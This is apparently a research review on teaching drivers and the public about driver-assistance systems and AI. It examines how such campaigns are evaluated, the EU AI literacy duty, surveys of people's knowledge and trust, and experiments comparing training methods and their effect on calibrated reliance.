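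The respondent from Pennsylvania said the hardest part was reaching a wider and more diverse population. No respondent reported measuring what the public learned.

### The National Academies' search for evidence

The most thorough search for results is the National Academies' *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education and Outreach* (2025), a project to help state agencies and others teach drivers. It examined websites, brochures, videos and manuals from 60 organisations. Nearly all of these materials explained what the systems are for and how they work. About half covered the systems' limitations, the conditions in which they are designed to operate, or the driver's responsibilities. Very few let learners apply or test what they had learned.

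The researchers also found potentially confusing wording in 56% of the materials on adaptive cruise control. Their example is the claim that the system keeps the car at a safe distance, but a gap that is safe on a dry road may be too short on a wet one. A driver who takes the claim literally will rely on the system too much, even though the material was meant to prevent this.

The team also reviewed 44 studies of training, in which only eight of the 101 groups of participants received no training. The researchers distinguish efficacy, whether an intervention works under ideal conditions, from effectiveness, whether it works in ordinary life. They found preliminary evidence of efficacy for drivers' understanding, use, trust and perceptions, but a lack of evidence that training works outside a research setting. A motoring club that cites these studies to support a leaflet is relying on results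 from people who came to a laboratory, gave the material their attention and often drove a simulator immediately afterwards.

The National Academies report details gaps in the studies, even as evidence of efficacy. Two-thirds measured some aspect of how people used the system, such as where they looked or how they kept their lane, which none of the public campaigns measured. But only four tested people both before and after the training. Many measured trust only after people had taken the training and driven with the system, so the effects of the two cannot be separated. There is no validated test of whether a driver understands a system correctly. The separate experiments, some of which compare trained and untrained drivers, are a better guide to what teaching can achieve.

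The project produced a guide, the National Academies' *Evaluating and Delivering Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education* (2025), which notes that no authoritative standard exists for such education. The GHSA (2026), the association of state highway safety offices, dates its publication to January 2026. The guide has eight steps, from choosing an audience to distributing the material. The seventh is to ask members of the target audience for feedback, which is more than most road safety campaigners did. No step checks whether people drive differently afterwards, so an agency that followed the guide would produce good materials but no evidence of their effect on driving.

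The researchers searched US vehicle safety standards and found no requirement to educate drivers about these systems. In March 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the road safety agency NHTSA put information about the limitations of partial automation on its website.

### AI literacy and Article 4

Governments have mostly taught people about AI through employers, schools and online courses, under the name of AI literacy. The European Union went furthest by making AI literacy a legal duty. Article 4 of the AI Act, which began to apply in February 2025, obliged organisations that supply AI systems (providers) or use them professionally (deployers) to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. It did not cover people who use a chatbot privately at home.

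The EU weakened the AI literacy duty in 2026 but kept it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI to simplify the Act. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission wanted to remove the duty on organisations and require only itself and the member states to encourage literacy. The European Parliament rejected this in March 2026 and proposed a duty to "support" literacy, which is close to the final wording. The law took effect on 27 July 2026. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, summarises the result as a mandatory duty with no required outcome.

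The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now requires providers and deployers to take measures that support the development of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf, but they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The legislators explain that a strict obligation did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. The Commission must now publish practical examples of compliance, and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives.

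The explanation is reasonable on cost, and a duty to guarantee "sufficient" literacy was hard to enforce when nobody had defined "sufficient". But the change also removes the main reason an employer might have had for testing its staff. A company can meet the new duty by offering a course, and the law does not require anyone to check whether employees then accept fewer wrong answers from the company's chatbot.

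The definition of AI literacy did not change. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which reproduces the current text, defines it as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people to deploy AI in an informed way and to become aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. This awareness comes early in the chain of outcomes.

The Commission also keeps a repository of organisations' AI literacy practices so that they can learn from each other. According to data.europa.eu's *Helping citizens understand AI*, the practices came from two surveys. The repository lists what organisations have tried, but doesn't show which practices worked.

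### National programmes, schools and a mass course

National programmes tend to set targets for the number of people trained. In January 2026 the British government raised its goal from 7.5 million to 10 million workers with AI skills by 2030, and offered free courses to adults. The programme aims to improve skills and productivity, and the natural measure of its progress is how many people complete a course. In the United States, an executive order of April 2025 made AI literacy and proficiency for young people a national policy, largely to prepare a workforce, and set up a White House task force and a national student competition. These are reasonable aims, but the number of people trained, like the number of impressions, measures only exposure. It is still the better measure of the two, since someone who finishes a course has at least paid attention.

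Elements of AI is a free online course that the University of Helsinki and the Finnish company Reaktor launched in 2018. Its first goal was to teach the basics of AI to 1% of Finland's population, and more than a million people around the world have since enrolled. The course is a serious introduction to how AI works, with explanations of search, probability and neural networks, and exercises. Most of it covers the principles behind AI systems, and knowing these does not enable a learner to judge whether a particular answer about a drug interaction is right.

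In May 2025 the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a draft school framework that comes closer to calibration. The abilities it lists include deciding whether to accept, revise or reject AI output, which is a fair description of appropriate reliance and something a teacher could test. The legislators of the Digital Omnibus mention the framework as one the Commission and governments could draw on when supporting employers. The OECD also plans to assess media and AI literacy in 2029 as part of PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds. Depending on the tasks, that could become the first large measurement of whether young people can tell good AI output from bad, though comparing countries would not show which lessons caused the differences.

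### Campaigns that also promote adoption

| Programme | What the organisers wanted | Furthest outcome they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-Drive campaign | Fewer misconceptions, safe driving, wider awareness of benefits | Exposure |
| Hi-Drive courses | More frequent and more correct use | Intention |
| MyCarDoesWhat | Better-informed drivers and fewer crashes | Attitude, from social media posts |
| Tech-Celerate Now | Faster adoption in trucking | Survey answers |
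| Article 4 | Support for staff's AI literacy | None required |
| British skills programme | 10 million workers with AI skills | Number trained |
| Elements of AI | Basic knowledge for a broad public | Number enrolled |

Several of these programmes aim to increase use, although some of the people they reach already trust the systems too much. Beckmann and colleagues cite a study of 50 drivers who had spent a year using a car that steers and keeps its distance. Drivers had misused the system in 57% of the safety-critical events involving it, for example by taking their hands off the wheel or using it away from motorways. The more favourably drivers viewed the system, the more likely they were to misuse it. Drivers who liked it may have used it more, so the study doesn't prove that enthusiasm caused the misuse. Even so, it is risky to treat a better opinion of the technology as a sign of safer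 driving.

Promoting a system also changes how many people use it, and so how many could misuse it. Suppose 40 of every 100 drivers use lane-keeping, and a fifth of them, or 8, use it where they shouldn't. If a campaign raises the number of users to 50 and the new users behave like the old ones, 10 drivers will misuse the system. To get back to 8, the campaign must cut the misuse rate among all users from 20% to 16%. A campaign can therefore teach drivers about a system's limitations and still increase the number who misuse it.

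But the ten new users also gain whatever protection the system gives them on good roads. The case for promotion is strong for some functions. Emergency braking acts only when a collision is close and requires nothing of the driver beforehand, so drivers who switch it off lose protection and should be told to leave it on. The older people in the Hi-Drive courses who disabled functions they didn't understand were relying on them too little, and raising their trust would be an improvement.

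A campaign can encourage both adoption and caution if it promotes a function and teaches where not to use it. Hi-Drive's courses tried to do this, and participants ended up better informed and more willing to use the systems. But no programme covered here has demonstrated a fall in trust or use where one was needed. In the Hi-Drive questionnaires, every attitude that changed significantly moved in favour of the systems, and the analysis of MyCarDoesWhat looked for more positive conversation and found it.

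The organisers' interests make them less likely to seek such a fall. Hi-Drive's partners hope that wide acceptance will lead to "purchase and use, enabling viable business models" for automated driving. The AI Act's purposes include promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI as well as protecting against harm. An organisation that has to report growing acceptance to its funders would find it awkward to present a drop in willingness to use lane-keeping as a success, even if it occurred only on country roads in the rain.

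A questionnaire could easily measure that drop. Hi-Drive asked people how willing they were to use lane-keeping. It could have asked separately about a motorway in daylight and a wet road with worn markings. A good course would have raised willingness on the motorway and lowered it on the wet road. The answers would still only be intentions, but they would show whether people intended to use lane-keeping in suitable conditions.

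## Surveys of what people know and how much they trust

Surveys can show campaigners which limitations drivers have never heard of and whether people who know more about a system trust it less, but they cannot establish that teaching people would change their trust. People who know more may differ from others in age, experience or enthusiasm for technology, and some may have read up on a system because they had begun to doubt it.

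DeGuzman and Donmez's *Knowledge of and Trust in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* appears to give an example of this last problem. They surveyed 102 drivers in the United States and Canada who owned a car with adaptive cruise control or lane-keeping, and 262 who had never used either system. Non-owners who had learned about the systems from two or more sources, such as a manual and a friend, trusted them about 0.3 points more on a five-point scale. Lane-keeping owners who had used three or more sources trusted it 0.45 points less. The researchers suggest that owners look for information after the car does something unexpected. If so, some of their doubt came before they looked, and the survey does not show that information lowers trust.

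### What drivers know

DeGuzman and Donmez gave people 51 statements about adaptive cruise control and 38 about lane-keeping, and asked whether each was true and how confident they were. They marked owners' answers against the manual for their own car. They used signal detection theory to separate sensitivity, or how well people told true statements from false ones, from response bias. Sensitivity is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. A score of 0.62 means that a driver given one real ability and one imaginary one would rate the real one as more likely about 62% of the time. A negative bias is again a leaning towards "yes", here towards believing that the system can do something.

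| | Cruise control: owners | Cruise control: non-owners | Lane-keeping: owners | Lane-keeping: non-owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Bias | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.27 | −0.05 |

Owners knew no more than people who had never used the systems, but they were more likely to believe the systems could cope. Owners may have gained this confidence through experience, because failures are rare. People who think well of such systems may also be more likely to buy them.

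Most mistakes involved overrating the system, which is more dangerous than underrating it. People wrongly answered 39 to 45% of the questions where a mistake meant overrating the system, but fewer than 25% of those where it meant underrating it. More than a third thought that lane-keeping performs evasive steering. People's average confidence in their wrong answers was between 4.5 and 5.6 out of 7, which gave them little reason to look up the correct ones.

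Among non-owners, better knowledge was associated with lower trust. After adjusting for age, education, income and familiarity with technology, a sensitivity score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 0.2 points less trust in adaptive cruise control, a small difference. The link was not statistically significant among owners, and DeGuzman and Donmez conclude that knowledge of specific capabilities has no significant influence on trust once people have used a system. However, the data are insufficient to show that owners differ from non-owners. The regression slope for adaptive cruise control was −1.58 for non-owners and −0.89 for the 94 owners. The confidence interval for owners, about −2.1 to +0.3, includes both no link and a stronger link than the one among non-owners.

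In a follow-up, 193 of the participants said how likely they would be to do other things while driving, such as texting or eating. Those who trusted the systems more expected to do these things more, and knowledge made no further difference. Having the systems on mattered more than trust did. Among non-owners, imagining both systems switched on went with a rise of 0.42 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.14 for each extra point of trust.

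DeGuzman and Donmez suggest that teaching should stress that the systems are fallible and that the driver remains in charge, rather than cover every limitation. Their later training experiments can test this advice, which a survey can't do.

Most research on owners has covered people who bought their cars new, although about 70% of the passenger vehicles sold in the United States are used. *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Mason, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 3,466 American drivers for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity that motoring clubs help fund. Among buyers of new cars, 44% gave themselves the top rating for understanding adaptive cruise control, compared with 38% of used-car buyers. But both groups scored 65% on a true-or-false test. Since guessing every answer would give 50% on average, a driver who knew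 30% of the answers and guessed the rest would average 65%.

Even so, 79% of both groups agreed that they could trust adaptive cruise control. Only 12% of new-car buyers and 6% of used-car buyers remembered the seller explaining when it might not work as expected. Of the people who had recently rented a car with the system, 78% used it, but only 19% said anyone had mentioned it to them.

The survey ended with a small experiment in which everyone received a link to about five minutes of teaching material, with one of four randomly chosen messages. Of those who got a plain invitation, 14% opened the link, compared with 6% of those told how many test questions they had got right. Overall, 4% looked at any of the information. In the same survey, 88% said they would want to learn about a new car's systems when buying it, and nearly half of those said they would spend more than 15 minutes doing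 so. The end of a paid survey is a poor time for a lesson, but campaigners should be wary of basing plans on how much people say they want to learn. Those who use quizzes, as MyCarDoesWhat did, should also check that low scores do not put people off.

Drivers in other countries also overestimate their systems. The British Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies, concludes that drivers frequently overrate how well the systems handle bad weather and complex traffic. In a Chinese survey of more than 700 people, only 9% knew that Tesla's camera-based Autopilot could not accurately detect pedestrians at night. Only one of the 59 studies took place in the United Kingdom, so the review provides little evidence about British drivers.

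### Why lower trust does not prove better calibration

The British reviewers say calibration improves when trust moves closer to what the system can do, whether that means more trust or less. This is the right test, but they do not always apply it. In the Chinese survey, people trusted Autopilot less if they better understood that drivers must be ready to take over, and the reviewers call this improved calibration. But the survey compared different people at one time, so it could not show that anyone's calibration improved, and it did not measure how much trust Autopilot deserved.

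Trust ratings don't correspond to failure rates, so if a driver rates their trust in adaptive cruise control at 3.5 out of 5, nobody can say whether that is too high. The drivers in DeGuzman and Donmez's study overrated the systems more often than they underrated them, so a modest fall in average trust would probably improve calibration. But if a driver who already switches the system off in heavy rain loses the confidence to use it on a clear motorway, their trust falls and their calibration gets worse.

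How much people use or accept AI does not show whether their trust is calibrated either, as Irlenbusch (2026) notes in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments.

Separate trust ratings for each situation are easier to compare with what the system can do. In one study that the British reviewers describe, drivers rated their trust in a system in rain, on a curved highway, at night and with a deer crossing the road, before and after a real drive. Their trust fell, even though they did not encounter all of these situations. The reviewers again interpret this as better calibration. That is reasonable for any situation the car handles badly, but if it handles curves well, lower trust there is worse calibration.

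### AI literacy and openness to AI

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), 64% of 301 people surveyed online predicted that those who knew more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

Tully and colleagues' seven studies mostly found that people with lower AI literacy are more receptive to AI. The first compared 27 countries, using an index of AI education, skills and jobs to measure literacy, and found that people were more receptive in countries with lower literacy. In the others, students and online participants took a test of 17 or 25 questions, and those with lower scores were more open to using AI, for instance to complete university assignments. The tests of individuals are stronger evidence,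 because the countries differ in much besides literacy.

People with low scores rated AI as less capable and less ethical, and they feared it more. Tully and colleagues argue that they were still more receptive to it because it seems magical to them. Someone who does not know how a program can predict whether a joke is funny without having a sense of humour may feel awe when it does, and awe makes people want to use it. The seventh study supports this explanation. When the tasks did not seem to need human qualities, people with higher literacy were more receptive instead.

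Receptivity is willingness to use AI, which may or may not be justified for a given task. The reversal may mean that AI-literate people distinguish between kinds of task, but the researchers recorded only preferences, not how well the AI did the tasks. The findings still matter for programmes meant to increase both understanding and use of AI. Tully and colleagues warn that demystifying AI may reduce its appeal, but they did not test this by teaching anyone about AI.

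Surveying the same people twice gives some idea of whether knowledge or trust came first. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* describes a study by Goyanes, Utz and de Zúñiga (2026) that did this in the United States, Spain and Chile. AI literacy affected trust in AI-generated news only through people's attitudes to AI. Such a survey cannot rule out a third factor, such as a job that teaches people about AI and also gives them a good opinion of it. General trust in AI-generated news also does not show whether people believed the accurate stories and doubted the false ones.

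### Is moderate knowledge best?

*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* claims that moderate AI literacy gives the best-calibrated trust. If this were true, a campaign could teach people too much. The paper concludes that education should aim for this moderate level rather than make people as familiar with AI as possible.

The one study it cites for this pattern does not support it. In *Modeling public trust in AI cognitive capabilities*, Alruwaili, Alasmari and colleagues (2025) asked 400 adults to rate their familiarity with AI and their confidence in its ability to make simple decisions, make complex ones and recall information. Confidence rose with familiarity. The researchers acknowledge that they had no data on how accurate the AI was, so they measured trust but not calibration. When they compared confidence on each task, they split people into only two groups, with high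 and low familiarity, and two groups cannot reveal a peak in the middle.

A much larger study suggests that people with a little knowledge of AI are most at risk of relying on it too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. They expected people with no background in AI to be wary of it, people with a little to rely on it too much, and people with a lot to rely on it appropriately. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with slight knowledge to overrate what they know. The results broadly matched their expectations. People with the least background were slightly more likely to reject AI advice, while over-reliance appeared at low levels of knowledge and levelled off at the highest.

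Taking advice is closer to real reliance than a trust rating is. But the researchers did not change what people knew about AI, and their measure of background combines knowledge, familiarity and experience, so the study cannot show that a course would move anyone along the curve.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public and finds that the military group has better-calibrated views of AI and is less prone to over-reliance. The paper suggests that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce that risk. It has a similar limitation, because the academy selects its students and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the training from the kind of people who receive it.

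On this evidence, campaigners have no good reason to stop at teaching people a moderate amount. They have more reason to worry about short courses that, like some skid courses, leave people with a little knowledge and a lot of confidence.

### Why self-rated knowledge is a weak measure

Knowledge can go with higher or lower trust, depending partly on how researchers measure knowledge. Some test people, while others ask them how much they know.

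| Source | People | Measure of knowledge | People with more knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeGuzman and Donmez | 262 non-owners | Test | Trusted the systems less |
| Department for Transport, on a Chinese survey | More than 700 people | Test | Trusted Autopilot less |
| Department for Transport, on a Canadian survey | 369 drivers | Test | Did not trust the systems more |
| The same Canadian survey | 369 drivers | Self-rating | Trusted the systems more |
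| Tully and colleagues | Students and online participants | Test | Were less receptive to AI for most tasks |
| Alruwaili and colleagues | 400 adults | Self-rating | Trusted AI more |

The Canadian survey, also by DeGuzman and Donmez, is the most informative because the same drivers supplied both measures. Self-ratings probably reflect confidence and ease with technology as well as knowledge, and people at ease with a system are likely to say both that they understand it and that they trust it. Men in that survey rated their understanding higher than women did, but the two groups did equally well on the test. The British review includes one exception, a Chinese study in which drivers' ratings and test results broadly agreed, though its researchers were cautious about comparing the two because the scoring differed. Asking people after a course how well they understand a system may therefore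 mainly measure how confident the course has made them.

Comparing confidence with test scores is an improvement, but a ratio of the two near 1 does not necessarily mean that they match. Mason and colleagues used this ratio as a sign of how well they matched, dividing each driver's confidence, as a percentage of the maximum, by the percentage of correct answers. New-car buyers averaged 1.09 for adaptive cruise control, close to the apparent ideal of 1. However, a driver who guessed every answer would get about 50% right, and would also have a ratio of 1 if they reported confidence halfway between "slight" and "moderate". That driver's ratio should be zero, because someone who is only guessing should report no confidence.

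## Experiments that teach drivers about automation

To test whether teaching changes drivers, several teams have randomly assigned them lessons that ranged from an owner's manual to laps of a test track. Quiz scores rose after almost every lesson. Drivers' decisions improved much less reliably, and most of the experiments had no untaught group for comparison.

Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025) ran two experiments at Pennsylvania State University for the AAA Foundation, reported in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding*. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), from the universities of Michigan and Massachusetts, tested their trainees on real roads in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*. DeGuzman's doctoral thesis, *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2023), supervised by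 Donmez, tested the advice from DeGuzman and Donmez's survey that drivers should be taught their responsibility instead of every limitation. Researchers at the Japan Automobile Research Institute gave drivers a short lesson before a 15-minute highway drive in an experiment published in 2026.

| Experiment | Drivers | Lessons compared | Test | Untaught group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, first | 60 | Basic video; video plus drivers' own errors; video plus corrected quiz | Simulator, same visit | None |
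| Pennsylvania, second | 60 | Watching or practising, on video or in a car | Simulator, same visit | None |
| Michigan | 36 | Owner's manual; tablet summary; simulator practice | Real road, within a week | None |
| DeGuzman, online | 62 | List of limitations; driver's responsibility | Dashcam clips, up to 9 weeks later | None |
| DeGuzman, simulator | 40 | The same two | Simulator, same visit | 14 drivers |
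| Japan | 55 | Capabilities; limitations | Highway drive, same visit | 20 drivers with minimal instructions |

### Knowledge

Everyone in the first Pennsylvania experiment watched a video about adaptive cruise control, lane-keeping and partial automation, which combines cruise control with continuous steering. The video explained what each system does, how to switch it on and off, and where it is unreliable. One group of 20 watched only the video. The driver-issues group also learned about overtrust, distraction and false assumptions. The feedback group took a quiz beforehand, saw the right answers and discussed their mistakes with the experimenter.

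Quiz scores on cruise control rose from 70% to 82% in the basic group, from 75% to 86% in the driver-issues group and from 62% to 91% in the feedback group. Zhang and colleagues conclude that feedback was the most effective. Its advantage is probably smaller than it looks, because the feedback group started lowest and had the most room to improve, and because the quiz after the lesson repeated the questions whose answers this group had just seen. On the other two systems, the feedback group's gains were not reliably larger than the other groups'.

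The second experiment compared a video with a lesson in a real car on a one-mile test track. In-car learners averaged 91% on the final quiz and video learners 87%, but the in-car learners had started higher. The raw gains were almost identical, at 14.3 and 14.0 points. The car's advantage, which was statistically significant, appears only after adjusting for starting scores and other differences. The adjustment is reasonable, since people who start high have less to learn, but the benefit is small for a lesson that requires a car, an instructor and a closed track.

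In Michigan, 12 people read owners' manuals, 12 read a summary with pictures on a tablet, and 12 practised eight difficult situations in a simulator. All three groups improved greatly. Multiple-choice scores rose by about 49 percentage points in the manual group and by 18 points more than that in the tablet group. At a follow-up within a week, the tablet group's extra gain was 14 points and no longer statistically significant. With groups this small, the more useful finding is that people learned from the manual when they were asked to sit down and read it.

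### Decisions at the system's limits

After their lessons, drivers in the first Pennsylvania experiment went through nine short simulator scenarios. Most included a limitation listed in the video, such as fog, a dark tunnel or a sharp curve, and drivers were told to switch the system off when they thought it had reached its limits. All three groups made the right decision about 70% of the time. The feedback group, which had gained the most on the quiz, reacted no faster than the others.

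Drivers' decisions depended far more on the driving situation than on the lesson. In heavy traffic, 98% responded correctly, but only 43% switched off cruise control in the dark tunnel and 48% switched off lane-keeping where the lines had faded. In two scenarios the system could handle the road, so drivers should have left it on. However, 22% switched off lane-keeping on an ordinary road, and 42% made the wrong decision about partial automation on a moderate highway curve.

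Comparing the faded lines with the ordinary road gives a d′ of about 0.7, slightly below the 0.86 of the unwarned user in the worked example, even though all of these drivers had just had a lesson. This estimate uses only two scenarios, but few driving experiments allow the calculation, because few include situations in which the driver should leave the system alone.

Zhang and colleagues programmed the systems in this experiment to work properly throughout, even in the tunnel and on the faded lines, so that drivers would have to act on what they knew about the limitations. A few drivers said afterwards that they had left a system on because they saw nothing go wrong. This was a mistake by the video's rules, but the system they were relying on was working. On real roads, too, a driver whose car has handled nineteen tunnels has some reason to expect it to handle the twentieth.

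The driver-issues group kept a steadier lane position, with a standard deviation of 36 cm, compared with 45 cm in the feedback group (p = 0.016) and 42 cm in the basic group (p = 0.075). These drivers may have become more careful, but they were no better at deciding when to switch the system off.

The second experiment gives the clearest evidence that drivers' decisions do not always match their knowledge. Each group had 15 drivers, and each driver faced nine limitations.

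| Lesson | Quiz score afterwards | Correct decisions (of 135) | Delay with cruise control | Trust (scale of 12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video, watching | 85% | 96 (71%) | 8.2 s | 58 |
| Video, practising | 89% | 94 (70%) | 5.8 s | 66 |
| Car, watching | 93% | 90 (67%) | 5.6 s | 62 |
| Car, practising | 89% | 92 (68%) | 10.0 s | 52 |

The group with the highest quiz score made the fewest correct decisions, and the group with the lowest score made the most. These differences in decisions are well within what chance could produce. A real difference of several percentage points in either direction is still possible, but there is no sign that the extra knowledge carried over into driving.

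Drivers who practised in the car took longer to respond when cruise control reached its limits than those who only watched from the passenger seat. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because handling an unfamiliar system in an unfamiliar car is mentally demanding. Practising in the car also lowered learners' trust in the system, whereas skid courses seem to raise drivers' confidence in themselves. But the 14-point gap in trust between the two practice groups made almost no difference to their decisions.

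Zhang and colleagues also suggest that in-car training helped in situations like those on the track, and give the sharp curve with cruise control and the construction zone as examples. But car and video learners did equally well in those two scenarios combined, with 36 correct decisions out of 60 in each group. The sharp curve with partial automation is a better example, since 29 of 30 car learners decided correctly there, compared with 23 of 30 video learners. In most other scenarios the video learners did slightly better, perhaps because videos can show a wider range of situations.

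The 540 trials in the second experiment included 28 collisions. Twelve occurred with cruise control on the sharp curve, where drivers apparently either did not see the curve coming or expected the system to slow down for it. Eight occurred in heavy traffic, the one scenario in which cruise control failed to keep its distance. Every driver had learned about the limitations of cruise control less than two hours earlier.

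Both experiments compared lessons with each other, so they don't show whether teaching is better than no teaching. DeGuzman describes a simulator study by Carney, Gaspar and Horrey (2022) that included untaught drivers. People who had studied material from an owner's manual took over fastest, ahead of owners with six months' experience of cruise control, and drivers with neither were slowest. A lesson can therefore help more than experience, at least soon after people have taken it. But in a test-track study by Victor and colleagues (2018), 30% of drivers failed to avoid an inflatable car standing in their lane, despite classroom teaching about the system's limits and reminders to watch the road. Many of those who hit it had trusted the car to deal with it.

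### What drivers did on real roads

The Michigan learners drove a rented car for about 37 minutes, mostly on highways, with an experimenter beside them while cameras recorded the dashboard and the driver's actions. Those who had read the tablet summary switched on lane-keeping 1.40 times as often as the manual group, and cruise control 1.45 times as often. The simulator group did not differ significantly from either group.

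Zhang and colleagues in Michigan describe this as safer engagement, but they measured how often and for how long drivers used the systems, not whether conditions were suitable. More frequent activation could mean that drivers switched the system off before each difficult stretch and on again afterwards, which would be good calibration. It could also mean that they kept switching it off by accident, or used it where it should have stayed off. The cameras that recorded each activation might have let the researchers tell these cases apart.

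Drivers also left the systems on for longer as the trip progressed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to rising confidence, which may have come from the drive as much as from the lesson. Older drivers kept lane-keeping on for about 36 seconds longer at a time than middle-aged drivers, and cruise control for about 45 seconds longer.

### A list of limitations, or the driver's responsibility

Most teaching material follows the owner's manual and lists situations where a system may fail. DeGuzman argues that this is impractical because a long list overloads working memory, drivers forget limitations they never encounter, and a voluntary lesson must be short enough for people to finish. Airlines had the same difficulty when they first taught pilots about automation by adding text to manuals. Casner and Hutchins (2019), who drew lessons for drivers from aviation, write that pilots could hardly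 learn and remember so much and were unlikely to keep looking it up. Unlike drivers, pilots also have to train for their job.

The list may be useful, because knowing about a limitation can help a driver who encounters it. In a simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2015), drivers who knew that cruise control does not react to stationary vehicles took over sooner when they came upon one. DeGuzman therefore had to show that drivers could do as well without the list.

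She made two videos of about eight minutes each. The limitation video covered 20 situations in which cruise control may not work and 21 for lane-keeping, which left less than 12 seconds for each. The responsibility video showed only two situations, a slower car cutting in and missing lane markings. It showed each one twice, once with a driver who was looking at a phone and crashed, and once with a driver who was watching the road and stepped in.

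Sixty-two Canadian drivers, half of whom had used both systems, each watched one of two videos. Before the video, after it, and again four to nine weeks later, they saw 16 dashcam clips and said what they would do if their car were using the two systems. The driver needed to intervene in half of the clips, so the design tests whether people can tell when to intervene, though only through what they say they would do.

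Drivers without experience became better at telling the two kinds of clip apart, whichever video they had watched, and the improvement lasted until the follow-up. Experienced drivers did not improve significantly. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because everyone saw the same clips three times and there was no comparison group without a video, though the researchers never told participants whether their answers were right.

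The limitation video did, however, shift response bias. Immediately afterwards, viewers were more inclined to take over whether or not they needed to, as the user in the worked example was after a general warning. This difference between the two groups had disappeared by the follow-up. Those who had seen the limitation video also trusted the systems less in clips where the systems could handle the situation, but that comparison includes ratings from before the videos, so part of the gap may have existed already.

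Interest in using the systems fell in 44% of the inexperienced drivers who saw the limitation video and in 13% of drivers in each of the other groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fifteen people complained that there were too many limitations, and two said they would not use the systems at all. If that response is common, a thorough list of limitations could cause under-reliance among the people it aims to prepare. The responsibility video did not solve the problem of distraction either. After watching one video or the other, nine people expected to do more things besides driving, and one said that lane-keeping gave "a larger margin for error" while texting.

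These results only partly support the argument about memory. The two groups did equally well on a knowledge test straight after the videos and again weeks later. If drivers forget lists, those who saw the limitation video should have done better on the first test and then lost their lead. DeGuzman did not test drivers' knowledge before the videos, so the results cannot show whether either video taught people anything about limitations. But they do show that spending most of a video on 41 limitations brought no measurable advantage over spending it on two.

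### Attention

Drivers look away from the road more when the car automates more of the driving. DeGuzman cites a study of everyday driving in which people using cruise control and lane-keeping together were five times as likely to browse on their phones as when the systems were off. Her simulator experiment tested whether an educational video could reduce this in a car that already monitors the driver's eyes. All 40 drivers had a monitor that showed a warning after they looked away for three seconds and beeped after four. Fourteen had only the monitor, 13 also watched the limitation video, and 13 also watched the responsibility video. The drivers could do a word-matching task on a tablet, which resembled searching for a song.

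Before any hazard appeared, the responsibility group had 75% fewer glances of three seconds or longer at the tablet than the untaught group (CI 35 to 90%) and 65% fewer than the limitation group (CI 4 to 87%). The responsibility group also spent more time than the limitation group looking at early signs of trouble, such as a car in the next lane closing on a slow lorry. When a conflict threatened, the responsibility group took over sooner than the untaught group, but the limitation group showed no such benefit.

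This is the best evidence in these experiments that a short lesson can change how people drive, though it comes from small groups. Before a hazard, the groups did not differ in the share of time they spent looking at the tablet. Once signs of a hazard appeared, the responsibility group gave the tablet less attention than untaught drivers did, but only when another car was about to change lanes, which their video had shown. They had no such advantage when the hazard was a braking vehicle, which neither video had covered. They may have learned something more specific than a general sense of responsibility.

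Taking over sooner also doesn't show that drivers judge the system better. Each driver met eight hazards, and the car could handle half of them by braking on its own. Drivers took over in 251 of about 290 usable cases, so they must have taken over in most of the cases where the car could have coped. The responsibility lesson may work because an unnecessary takeover does little harm on the road. It gives drivers a simple habit and spares them much of the harder judgment about when to rely on the system.

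The drivers in the Japanese experiment had never used partial automation. Twenty got minimal instructions, 15 learned what the system could do and how, and 20 learned its limitations. The capability group checked the car's display more than the others on two measures, and took over from the system faster than the limitation group. The researchers had expected the lesson on limitations to help most, but it may have slowed drivers down, since the capability group was no faster than the group with minimal instructions.

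### Trust and the first description

Trust rose in all three Japanese groups during the session, and neither lesson changed how fast it grew. The drivers evidently learned more about whether to trust the system from its consistent performance than from what they had heard beforehand. Those whose trust grew most also reported more mind-wandering. This is a correlation, but it suggests that using a reliable system can reduce the attention that a lesson has just increased.

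The result seems to conflict with older experiments in which the first description of a system mattered a great deal. DeGuzman describes a study by Beggiato and Krems (2013) in which people who read about more limitations of cruise control trusted it less. In a simulator study by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), one introduction to an automated driving system presented takeovers as rare and uncritical, while another put more emphasis on the system's limitations. Drivers given the first introduction trusted the system more and took longer to take over when a stationary vehicle blocked the way. Drivers with higher trust looked more at a side task and less at the road.

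The contrast between descriptions may explain the difference. Körber's reassuring introduction played down the event that drivers were about to face, whereas the Japanese lessons described the same system from two sides. The harm from a misleading introduction may outweigh the benefit of a slightly better one. Zhang and colleagues in Michigan, citing Beggiato and Krems, note that trust may fall sharply when drivers run into unexpected limitations. An introduction that oversells a system can therefore lead drivers to rely on it too much at first and too little after a bad surprise.

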